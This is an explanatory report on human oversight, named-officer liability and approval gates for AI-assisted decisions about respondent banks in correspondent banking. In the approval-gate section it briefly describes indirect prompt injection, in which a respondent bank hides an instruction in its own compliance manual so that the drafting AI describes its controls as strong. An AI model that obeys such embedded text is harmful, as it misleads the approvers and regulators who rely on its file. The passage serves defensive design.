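Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence) and disregard or override its output. Article 76(5) uses the Act's definition of an AI system but does not impose these duties. A correspondent can still use them as a checklist when deciding what an approver needs.

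Article 14(5) of the Act also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Subject to some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule is not a general four-eyes requirement and does not cover decisions about bank accounts.

### The United States

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The agencies also rescinded their 2021 statement on models in anti-money laundering systems. Of the withdrawn documents, that statement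 was the closest to the work of a correspondent bank's compliance staff.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The bulletin excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance covers a statistical model that scores a respondent's risk but not a language model that reads the file and writes the recommendation. If one product does both, the language model may influence the approver more than the score does, even though the guidance doesn't cover it.

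The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and the agencies have said they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In April, the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and does not appear to have come out since. The FDIC has published a separate request on how it should examine banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

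On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework that its examiners may use to assess generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", as US federal agencies now do. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes the two kinds of human control that the framework distinguishes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person monitors it and can step in.

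A human is in the loop when staff must approve an exit before it takes effect, and on the loop when payment screening stops transactions while staff watch for problems. An approver can stop a mistaken exit before it harms the respondent, but a monitor may notice a mistaken block only after payments have failed. Under the framework, the degree of human involvement should reflect the consequences of the system's actions, how independently it acts and how easily someone can reverse the result.

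The framework is more specific than Article 76(5) about the reviewer. The reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does. Clicking an approval button does not necessarily count as oversight. Capacity is perhaps the easiest requirement to overlook. A senior manager with forty AI-written files to approve in an afternoon may have the knowledge and authority to reject any of them but not enough time to check each one properly.

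Examiners can also sort uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind the tiers:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether it is reversible
- its impact on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether anyone can explain the output
- provenance

The OCC's highest tier is for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the OCC's examples for the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting among those for the second. By analogy, a system that closed respondents' accounts on its own would belong in the highest tier, and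 one that recommended closures to a manager would probably belong in the second. A closure that leaves a respondent with no dollar account would also score badly on reversibility.

The framework may underrate the risk of AI used for drafting. It treats a simple agent that can initiate transactions as potentially more dangerous than a sophisticated model used only for internal drafting. That makes sense if the draft is an internal memo, but in correspondent banking it may be the due diligence file on which the approver relies. An examiner who classed the system as a drafting aid could miss its effect on the decision.

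The OCC's framework sets no new requirements, so it creates no duty for the New York bank, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework applies to institutions that the OCC supervises, including federal branches of foreign banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own framework for state examiners in September 2026, according to Steptoe.

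Examiners were already asking about human oversight before the OCC published its framework. In June, anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as know-your-customer checks and sanctions screening. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October the agencies were also asking whether humans remained involved in key decisions and whether banks could trace what AI agents had decided. A bank that cannot answer these questions may attract closer scrutiny even though it has broken no rule on AI.

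In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to rewrite the rules on banks' anti-money laundering programmes. Under the proposal, FinCEN's director would consider several factors before taking enforcement or significant supervisory action against a bank. One is whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate that its programme is effective (FinCEN, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

This would not give banks immunity for using AI, since the tool must prove effective and is only one of several factors. But it would give them a reason to adopt such tools without an equal reason to review the results carefully. The fact sheet mentions no human role in AI-assisted decisions. The proposal would require the board, an equivalent body or senior management to approve the programme as a whole, which is different from approving a decision about a particular respondent.

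The comment period on FinCEN's proposed AML/CFT program rule ended on 9 June 2026, and the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final version, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final version since. On 17 November, FinCEN announced a separate proposal on customer due diligence, covered in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence at Financial Institutions* (2026).

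### Industry principles and guidance in Asia and the United Kingdom

The Wolfsberg Group's 2022 principles for using AI in financial crime compliance cover legitimate purpose, proportionate use, design and technical expertise, accountability and oversight, and openness and transparency. A bank remains responsible for decisions that rely on AI, whether it built the system or bought it. The principles are voluntary and let each bank choose how to approve individual decisions. The group's 2025 statement on monitoring is about detecting suspicious activity, so it is more relevant to the evidence in a respondent's file than to the decision about the relationship.

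Regulators in Asia have tended to start from the bank's overall responsibility. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2019 principles on AI hold the board and senior management accountable for the outcomes of AI applications. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI calls for a human in the loop during the early stage of deployment, but it concerns consumer protection. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk, which include human oversight among the controls.

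The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones, including those that make senior managers personally accountable. A correspondent bank in London therefore has to work out from general duties how carefully a manager must examine an AI-assisted recommendation.

| Rule or guidance | Decision covered | Human role required | Legal force |
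|---|---|---|---|
| Article 76(5) of the European Union regulation | Entry, refusal, keeping or ending a relationship, and changes in the extent of due diligence; restrictions not named | Meaningful intervention to ensure accuracy and appropriateness | Binding from 10 July 2027; application to respondent banks unsettled |
| AMLA draft monitoring guidelines | Monitoring of customers and transactions | Effective oversight where needed | Draft guidelines |
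| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on individuals | Human intervention on request in some cases | Binding, but gives a respondent bank no rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of high-risk systems, which are unlikely to include the assessment of respondents | Effective oversight; two people for remote biometric identification | Binding for systems within its scope |
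| OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (SR 26-2) | Use of quantitative models; generative and agentic AI excluded | No specific approval of individual decisions | Guidance, not enforceable |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54, as described by National Law Review | Banks' use of generative and agentic AI | Reviewer able to evaluate, reject, modify or halt, in proportion to the risk | Resource for examiners; no new duties for banks |
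| FinCEN programme proposal | Enforcement and significant supervisory action against banks | None specified for AI-assisted decisions | Proposed rule |
| Wolfsberg AI principles | Use of AI in financial crime compliance | Accountability and oversight, in a form the bank chooses | Voluntary |
| Hong Kong 2019 AI principles | Banks' use of AI generally | Board and senior management accountable for outcomes | Supervisory guidance |

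## How responsibility is attached to a named officer

Laws on AI rarely settle who is responsible for a bad decision about a respondent bank. But financial regulators make banks name the people who run important functions, and can penalise some of those people personally. A named officer is usually responsible for a whole function, such as the bank's controls against money laundering, and only sometimes for a particular decision.

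### Four roles that are easy to confuse

Suppose a London bank is considering opening a sterling account for a foreign respondent. An AI tool reads the respondent's documents and drafts the due diligence file, but it overlooks a page disclosing that two smaller banks will also use the account. The draft therefore reports no nested relationships. A senior manager approves the respondent, and criminals later move money through one of the smaller banks.

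The manager who approved the respondent bank answers for that decision, but how much blame she deserves depends on what she could have seen. If a page left out of the tool's summary was in the file and she signed without opening it, she was careless. If the bank gave her only the summary, she could hardly have known about the page, though she might have asked whether anyone had checked the summary.

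The officer in charge of anti-money laundering probably never saw the file but answers for the controls around it, including whether anyone tested the tool before staff relied on it and whether anyone still checks its drafts against the original documents. One missed page proves little against the officer, but if the tool had missed such pages for a year without anyone noticing, that would be much harder to defend.

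The owner of the AI system, often a technology or product manager, answers for fixing known faults, controlling changes and warning users about the tool's limits. The law seldom names this person. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022) suggest that banks consider having their technical teams overseen by people with specific responsibility for the ethical use of data. That role may not include a duty to check whether the tool summarises a respondent's documents accurately.

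The bank itself is liable for the breach. A regulator can fine it without first finding an individual at fault, and the bank cannot avoid liability by showing that each employee did a small part of the work competently. In a small bank, one person may hold two or three of the other roles, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which role they failed in.

### The United Kingdom

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to UK banks since 2016. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), regulators must approve people in the most senior roles before they start, while the bank certifies each year that staff in other roles that could cause harm are fit and proper. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

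Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the bank's affairs they manage. The bank also keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong, the regulator can use both documents to find out whose area it was.

One of the senior roles, SMF17, is the money laundering reporting officer. Staff report their suspicions to this officer, who decides whether to pass them on to the National Crime Agency. The officer also oversees the bank's compliance with the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) rules on anti-money laundering controls. These duties do not make the officer responsible for approving respondents, and a bank may give a different senior manager overall responsibility for the controls.

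The approver may not fall under the Senior Managers part of the regime. The Money Laundering Regulations require senior management to approve a foreign respondent, and define senior management by knowledge and authority. A regional head of correspondent banking could meet that definition without holding a role that needs the regulator's approval. The conduct rules would still require due skill, care and diligence, but the stricter duty of responsibility would not apply.

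That duty is the main legal route to penalising a senior manager for something the bank did. The regulator must show that the bank broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced it in 2016.

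Whether a manager acted reasonably depends on what they knew or should have known, and on whether they delegated sensibly and acted on warnings. A manager who delegates file preparation to an analyst would normally check that the analyst is competent and has time for the work. Delegating it to software plausibly calls for similar checks, such as asking for test results and finding out which documents the tool reads badly.

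The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, which offer some indication of what the regulator expects. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples cover tools that staff use to support their decisions, so they also apply to a tool that only drafts a file. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and seek expertise where they need it. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left staff with no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions.

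BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that these findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. He has a point, at least about approvers, because a manager still has no rule for how many AI-written files to recheck or how many errors to tolerate.

### The reform of the UK regime

The UK government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. HM Treasury (2026) announced in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* that it would repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and let regulators set their own rules. Firms had complained about having to update the statements for temporary delegations and changes in reporting lines. Some respondents to the consultation said the statutory requirements stop firms from diluting responsibilities through inconsistent internal governance.

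Most of the first changes to the regulators' own rules, set out in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, proposed a second round. Responses are due by 22 January 2027, and the regulators plan to introduce the final rules later that year, but much of the package depends on a bill that Parliament has not yet passed.

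Under the proposals, banks could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists these roles, mainly the chairs of board committees and the head of internal audit. The money laundering reporting officer is not on the list. Managers appointed by notification would still have the duty of responsibility.

Two other proposals could affect approvers more. The first would abolish annual certification. An approver below senior manager level would then be checked for honesty and competence on appointment and whenever the bank had a reason to do so. Under the second, according to Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026), banks would no longer keep submitting updated statements of responsibilities and maps. Responsibility for an AI tool may change hands several times as the bank moves it from a pilot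 to daily use, so without dated internal records, nobody may be able to prove who was in charge when the tool failed.

The regulators also want to remove SMF18, a role for senior people whose responsibilities fit no other role. A bank might have used it for an executive in charge of AI. A&O Shearman's account suggests that the change would apply to banks, but National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) describes it as limited to firms that only the FCA regulates. If it applies to banks, they will have to give those responsibilities to other senior managers, who may know less about the systems.

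### The European Union, the United States and Australia

From 10 July 2027, Article 11 of the EU's Regulation 2024/1624 will divide responsibility between two roles, a compliance manager and a compliance officer. The compliance manager, who sits on the bank's management body and so is in practice an executive, must ensure that the bank's policies and controls match its risks, that staff apply them, and that there are enough people and equipment to do so. The compliance officer runs the controls day to day, reports suspicious transactions and deals with the authorities. One person may do both jobs if the bank's size and risks justify it.

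Neither the compliance officer's job nor the compliance manager's in itself includes approving respondents, although the compliance manager belongs to the senior management that can give approval under Article 36. If an AI tool produces poor files because nobody has time to test it, the compliance officer should report the problem and the compliance manager should find the resources for testing. This division makes it harder for an executive to leave a weak control with a subordinate and claim not to have known about it.

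Article 11 also protects the compliance officer. The bank must shield the officer from retaliation and prevent commercial interests from unduly influencing the officer's decisions. The officer can report directly to the management body, and if the bank removes the officer, it must tell the supervisor whether the removal was related to how the officer did the job. Personal fines depend on national law, not Article 11. The EU's anti-money laundering directives require national law to allow sanctions against the managers and other individuals responsible for a breach.

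US banks must also designate a compliance officer. Under the banking agencies' existing rules, this person coordinates and monitors day-to-day compliance. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed broader wording that would make the officer responsible for establishing, implementing and overseeing compliance. The officer would also have to be located in the United States, although staff abroad could still do some of the work. For example, staff in another country could prepare an American correspondent's files on its respondents while the officer answerable for the programme worked in New York.

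In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law against money laundering, allows FinCEN to fine any partner, director, officer or employee who wilfully violates it, whether or not they hold this title. In civil cases FinCEN treats recklessness and wilful blindness as wilful. The US law covers more people than the UK duty of responsibility but applies only to worse conduct. An approver who honestly missed an error in an AI-written file would probably not face a FinCEN penalty, but one who kept signing despite knowing that the tool was unreliable might.

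Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024, resembles the British one. A bank must name an executive responsible for its anti-money laundering function, and executives must take reasonable steps to prevent certain failures. The regime differs mainly in its sanctions. Regulators can disqualify an executive, and the bank must cut the executive's deferred pay for failing in these duties, but the regime generally does not fine individuals for the failure itself.

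### What regulators have punished individuals for

The closest case to an AI control concerned U.S. Bank, which from 2004 to 2014 used software to look for suspicious transactions. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* explains that the bank capped the number of alerts instead of letting the software raise one whenever a transaction crossed a risk threshold. As a result, the bank failed to file thousands of suspicious activity reports on time. According to FinCEN, the bank set the cap to avoid paying for more investigations. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank in 2018.

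Two years later, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. It found that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. His spokesman replied, in Fox Business' *Feds hit ex-U.S. Bancorp exec with $450,000 money-laundering fine*, that he had overseen the anti-money laundering programme for only part of his time at the bank. A dated, British-style statement of responsibilities would at least have recorded when he was in charge of it.

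LaFontaine's case suggests that an officer is responsible for the settings of an automated control, and for leaving them in place after a warning. The software had worked as configured. A correspondent bank could repeat the mistake by letting an AI system refer only twenty respondents a month for human review because the bank has staff to review only twenty. Anyone who chose or knowingly accepted that limit would be in much the same position as LaFontaine, even if the approvers read all twenty files carefully.

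FinCEN's case against Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008, was closer to a case about ending a business relationship. MoneyGram sends money through a network of agents, some of whose outlets were helping to defraud customers. FinCEN fined Haider $1 million in 2014 for failures that included not terminating outlets despite strong evidence that they were involved in the fraud. Haider argued that the law allowed such penalties only against the company, but in 2016 a federal court in Minnesota refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters.

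Haider also accepted responsibility for how information moved inside the company. MoneyGram's fraud department collected reports on individual outlets, but the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive them. A bank can create the same gap with an AI tool if payment alerts are stored in one system and the tool drafts respondents' files from another. The officer who designed or accepted that arrangement would be responsible for it even if the tool correctly summarised everything it received.

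In the United Kingdom, the FCA fined Steven Smith, the money laundering reporting officer at Sonali Bank (UK), £17,900 and banned him from that role and from compliance oversight (*Final Notice*, 2016). The FCA also fined the bank £3,250,600 and stopped it from taking deposits from new customers for 168 days. Smith's conduct took place from 2011 to 2014, so the FCA judged it under the rules that preceded the Senior Managers regime.

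Smith's main failing was to vouch for controls he had not adequately tested. His annual monitoring plans were little more than task lists that did not explain what his staff would test or why. In August 2013, internal auditors found that his department had reviewed 17 trade finance files instead of the 75 the bank's procedures required. He noticed that staff were reporting surprisingly few suspicions but did not find out why, and he kept assuring the board that the controls worked. Those controls were mostly manual, but an officer who assures the board that an AI tool is reliable based on a handful of checked files would be making the same mistake.

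In all three cases, the person punished had received warnings or could see the problem in the organisation's records. None of them simply approved a customer because of a convincing but wrong recommendation. The cases therefore tell us more about the risks of running a bad control than about the risks of being misled by one. The individual fines were also small compared with the banks' penalties, at about 1/180 of the bank's penalty at Sonali and 1/400 at U.S. Bank. For Smith, losing the right to work in his field probably mattered more than the fine.

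### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

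An approver in correspondent banking could easily end up in this position. The approver's name is on the decision, but they did not choose the tool, cannot see how it reached its recommendation and may have only a few minutes for each file. The bank may even find this convenient, because it is easier to blame one manager for one bad approval than to admit that a tool has been misreading documents across hundreds of files.

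Holding only the approver responsible when the tool fails is a poor way to prevent the next mistake, because an approver can at best catch the error in one file. The system's owner can stop it from recurring in all of them, but has less reason to do so if the approver takes all the blame.

Smith's case fits Elish's description in part. The FCA accepted that he was overworked and that senior management gave him too little support. Besides running compliance, he trained staff, acted as data protection officer and took minutes at board meetings that could last a full day. The FCA also blamed the bank's former chief executive for failing to oversee and resource Smith's function. Smith, who had less power and a smaller budget, paid a fine, while the chief executive received only a public censure. The FCA explained that the chief executive was unlikely to pay a fine and might not be able to travel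 to the United Kingdom to defend himself.

The usual reply to Elish is that the problem lies in how organisations assign responsibility. On this view, it is fair to hold a named person responsible if they have the authority to refuse, the information to judge and enough time to use both. The law partly reflects this. The UK test is what someone in the manager's position could reasonably have done, and Article 11 requires a bank to resource its compliance functions. Both standards may offer less protection than they seem to, because a regulator applies them after the harm has occurred, when the missed warning looks obvious.

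The FCA also expected Smith to act on his lack of support. It listed steps he could have taken, such as going to the board or its audit committee, asking the auditors to look at the controls, seeking independent advice or reporting confidentially to the FCA. He took none of them and twice confirmed in annual reports that his resources were appropriate. The lesson for an approver is that signing a file without enough time to read it is worse than refusing to sign, because the signature implies that the time was sufficient. The decision record can preserve what the approver saw and how long they had.

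This defence works only in a bank where an approver can refuse without damaging their career. Article 11 protects the compliance officer from retaliation, but it does not mention a senior manager in the business who declines to approve a profitable respondent. That manager's authority to refuse may be mostly formal.

### Whether personal liability leads to refusal and exit

Personal liability could make de-risking worse, even where the bank would prefer to keep the respondent. Accepting a bad respondent can end a named officer's career, while the officer may gain nothing from the revenue a good one brings in. Regulators penalized LaFontaine, Haider and Smith for doing too little against financial crime, and FinCEN faulted Haider for not ending relationships. A cautious officer could reasonably conclude from these cases that ending a relationship is always the safer choice.

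AI recommendations probably strengthen the effect. If an officer keeps a respondent that the system recommended exiting, and the respondent later turns out to be laundering money, the bank's records will show that a named person overrode a correct warning. An officer who exits a respondent that the system recommended keeping also leaves an override in the records, but nobody has a reason to investigate it, so the officer can safely override the system only by exiting.

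Direct evidence for this is weak. According to HM Treasury, several firms reported that the UK's accountability rules deter foreign candidates for senior posts, particularly Americans. That suggests people take personal liability seriously, but it only concerns which jobs they accept. The firms also had an interest in lighter rules, and they blamed slow approvals and pay restrictions as well.

The US Government Accountability Office looked more directly at banks' decisions about accounts in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), which surveyed banks near the Mexican border. It estimated that about 80 per cent of them had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk because those customers attracted more regulatory scrutiny. The customers were not respondent banks, however, and the survey measured banks' concern about scrutiny rather than officers' fear of personal fines.

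The enforcement record also offers some evidence against the worry that the prospect of punishment makes officers overcautious. Smith kept reassuring his board after repeated warnings from auditors, and U.S. Bank limited its alerts for years. But according to Paul, Weiss, LaFontaine's penalty was the first that FinCEN imposed on a bank compliance officer, so American bank officers may have had less to fear before 2020 than they do now.

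To reduce any bias towards exit, a bank can make its officers answer for unjustified exits as well as for ignoring warnings. It could write that duty into the approver's statement of responsibilities and have someone outside the business review a sample of exits each year, including those in which the officer followed the system. An officer who knows that a reviewer may ask why a small Pacific bank lost its only dollar account has a reason to read the file before approving the closure. Removing personal liability could also reduce the bias, but it would protect officers who ignore warnings.

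## How an approval gate works, from AI recommendation to recorded decision

In correspondent banking, an approval gate prevents an AI system's recommendation from changing a respondent's account until one or more authorised people have approved the change. No bank appears to have published a full description of such a gate, so the one described here combines legal rules and published practice with design proposals, meaning features that seem sensible but have no public record of use in correspondent banking.

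### What AI does in bank due diligence today

Incore Bank, a Swiss bank whose customers include other banks, has tested AI on work similar to a correspondent bank's. Several AI agents extracted and validated customer information, gathered evidence, identified risk factors, scored the risk and created records for compliance staff. Kyndryl (2026), the technology company that ran the trial with Google Cloud, calls it a proof of concept, so the trial is not evidence that Incore uses the system in daily work.

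Kyndryl reports "up to 99% accuracy", but only for extracting data from onboarding documents. The PYMNTS headline *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* applies the figure to know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a whole, but a system can copy every owner's name correctly and still assign a bank the wrong risk rating. Even if extraction were 99 per cent accurate, an approver relying on 300 extracted facts would be relying on about three errors without knowing where they were.

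Kyndryl describes the risk assessment as "fully automated" and the process as human-governed. Both can be true if the agents propose a rating and a person decides whether to accept it. Crowdfund Insider's *Switzerland’s Incore Bank Pilots Agentic AI to Enhance Digital Onboarding* reports that people still assign the final risk ratings and make the onboarding decisions.

Osman Saçarçelik, Commerzbank's head of global anti-money laundering standards, told Ifrim (2026) that the realistic uses of language models were preparatory, such as researching new regulation, comparing requirements with existing policies, and drafting policies or risk assessments. Much of this work concerns a bank's internal rules rather than a customer's file. Experts still have to verify the results and remain accountable for the decisions. He also listed over-reliance on AI outputs as a risk.

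Bank of Singapore uses an AI tool to draft reports on how its private clients became wealthy. The tool cut the time per report from ten days to one hour, according to the bank's announcement in Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool to automate source of wealth*. A relationship manager refines the draft, and internal review teams then assess it. Managers used to read hundreds of pages to write these reports. They presumably read less now, so they may know the client less well when they check the draft.

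Payment firms use similar tools to check companies. The Paypers' *TransferMate deploys Vivox AI for global KYB automation* reports that the share of AI-generated results passing quality approval rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent in two weeks as senior analysts gave feedback, leaving about one in five that still fell short. These figures come from the companies involved. Analysts at another Vivox AI customer will approve every case and be able to trace each finding to its source, according to The Paypers' *COLIBRIX ONE picks Vivox AI for merchant KYB* (2026).

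Public accounts of AI in correspondent banking mostly concern payments. *How AML de-risking is reshaping correspondent banking* (van den Berg, 2025) describes analytics that learn a respondent's normal traffic and detect departures from it, including signs of nested relationships. There appears to be no public case of an AI system recommending that a correspondent end its relationship with a respondent. Banks rarely explain why they end these relationships, so some may use AI this way without disclosing it.

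### The six steps

Parts of the gate can draw on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published in July 2026. SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains. HSBC and JPMorgan Chase were among the eight companies that helped develop it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Fintech News Singapore notes that it is for agents that can act on their own, not those that only make recommendations. A tool that drafts due diligence files would therefore fall outside it until the tool was connected to the systems that carry out decisions.

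In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* on the FSB's draft AI guidance, JPMorgan Chase sets out its own ideas on agents' access rights, human approval and records, but concedes that many of these practices are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. Neither the response nor the FSB's draft covers respondent banks. The Wolfsberg Group, which writes for correspondent banks, says on its *Innovation* page that it is increasingly focused on the move to agentic AI, but the page lists no guidance on agents.

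| Step | Input | Output | Who may act | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assemble | Respondent's documents, public records, payment data | Draft file and recommendation, with a source for each statement | AI system that can read these records but not change them | Published practice |
| 2. Check sources | Draft file and original documents | Corrected file and list of corrections | Analyst | Published practice |
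| 3. Challenge | Corrected file | Written objections or conditions | Compliance officer with no business targets | Independence from Basel guidelines; written challenge on every file is a design proposal |
| 4. Decide | File, objections and any reply from the respondent | Signed decision with reasons | Authorised approver or approvers | Senior approval of entry is law in some countries; the rest is mostly bank policy |
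| 5. Release | Signed decision | Change to the account, its limits or its messaging access | Separate software that contains no AI | Checkpoint from SAFR; separate software is a design proposal |
| 6. Seal | Everything from steps 1 to 5 | Record that nobody can alter unnoticed | Record system; auditors may read | Record-keeping is published practice; sealing is a design proposal |

The draft file can leave out relevant information, which is harder to notice than a false statement because there is nothing on the page to check. A simple remedy is to have the system list every document it received but did not cite. A dishonest respondent bank could also manipulate the draft. JPMorgan Chase warns of indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text in a document as an instruction. Respondents supply much of their own files, so one could use its compliance manual to hide an instruction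 that the system describe the bank's controls as strong.

At the second step, an analyst who checks only the statements in the draft could miss an important page that the draft omits, even if every source link is correct. The analyst should therefore always read a few documents in full, such as the ownership chart and the latest audit of financial crime controls. This takes time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the tool. The vendor Vivox AI claims that due diligence at TransferMate fell from about 60 minutes a case to under 15, which would leave little time to read an audit report.

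Compliance should look for reasons why a factually correct file might still lead to the wrong decision, rather than repeat the analyst's check, which adds little. For example, the country score may be too crude, or restricting the relationship might control the risk just as well as ending it. Asking the same AI model to find faults in its own draft may catch some errors, but the model is likely to miss the same problems again, so this should not replace a person's challenge.

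An approver can fail by signing without reading or by signing something too vague. An instruction such as "Restrict higher-risk activity" leaves operations staff to decide which payments to stop. The approver should sign the exact change, such as a block on dollar payments for the respondent's money-transfer customers until 30 June. The signature should apply to one version of the file, so if someone adds a document afterwards, the approver has to look at the file again.

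The software can still apply a correct decision to the wrong account, or to only one of the respondent's three accounts. After each release, it should read back the state of every account and send it to the approver, who can compare it with what they signed. The last step, recording the decision, fails if the record contains only a link to a news report that the newspaper later changes or deletes, so the bank needs to keep a copy of what the approver saw.

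### One approver, two or a committee

The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. In this gate, the trigger is any change to a respondent's access. The bank must also decide how many people have to approve. JPMorgan Chase suggests considering an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. Its options include approval by one person and dual authorisation.

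Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB proposes a similar test in a Business Times letter, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, but also considers the value at risk. That factor could mislead a correspondent bank, because a small account may be the respondent's only access to dollars. The tiers below therefore depend on what the respondent could lose.

| Decision | Approval | Basis |
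|---|---|---|
| Request information or increase monitoring | One analyst | Design proposal |
| Keep a respondent unchanged after a review | One approver | Design proposal |
| Emergency restriction | One duty officer, for up to 72 hours | Design proposal |
| Accept a new respondent | Two approvers, one from senior management | Senior approval is law in some countries; second signature is a design proposal |
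| Impose a lasting restriction | Two approvers | Design proposal |
| Carry out an exit the law requires | One person confirms the respondent's identity and another checks that staff have found every account | Design proposal |
| Exit by choice, where the respondent has another account in the currency | Two approvers, one from senior management | Design proposal |
| Exit by choice, where it has no other known account or the bank has recently left others in the same country | Committee | OCC guidance suggests committee review; the triggers are a design proposal |

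The Basel Committee's guidelines on correspondent banking do not call for two signatures on any of these decisions. Two-person approval helps only if the second person judges the case independently, which may not happen when one approver works for the other. The two should therefore come from different reporting lines, normally the business and compliance. If they disagree, the case goes to the bank's committee.

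A committee can consider several cases together, but each member may assume that someone else has read the file, and responsibility can be hard to trace. The bank can limit both problems by recording each member's vote by name and making one member the named officer for the decision.

Pan's letter cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The cost should matter less in correspondent banking because correspondents make far fewer decisions. A bank that reviewed each of its 2,000 respondents once a year would make about eight decisions per working day. If it leaves most of those relationships unchanged, only a few cases a week will need two people.

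### What the approver sees and writes

A bank has to choose whether approvers see the AI recommendation before or after they form their own view. If they see it first, they can work faster and concentrate on its weak points, but they may give it too much weight. In the design proposed here, approvers record a provisional decision and their main reason for it before the system shows its recommendation. They may then change their decision, but both entries stay in the record. The evidence on whether this improves decisions comes mainly from other fields.

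Hiding the recommendation may not be enough if the same system wrote the summary, because its choice of facts may reveal the answer. For example, a summary that opens with three old fines and leaves the new compliance team until page nine favors ending the relationship. Approvers should therefore make their provisional decision using a fact sheet with a fixed order, the analyst's corrections and the main source documents. This takes longer, so a bank might reserve it for decisions that need two people or a committee.

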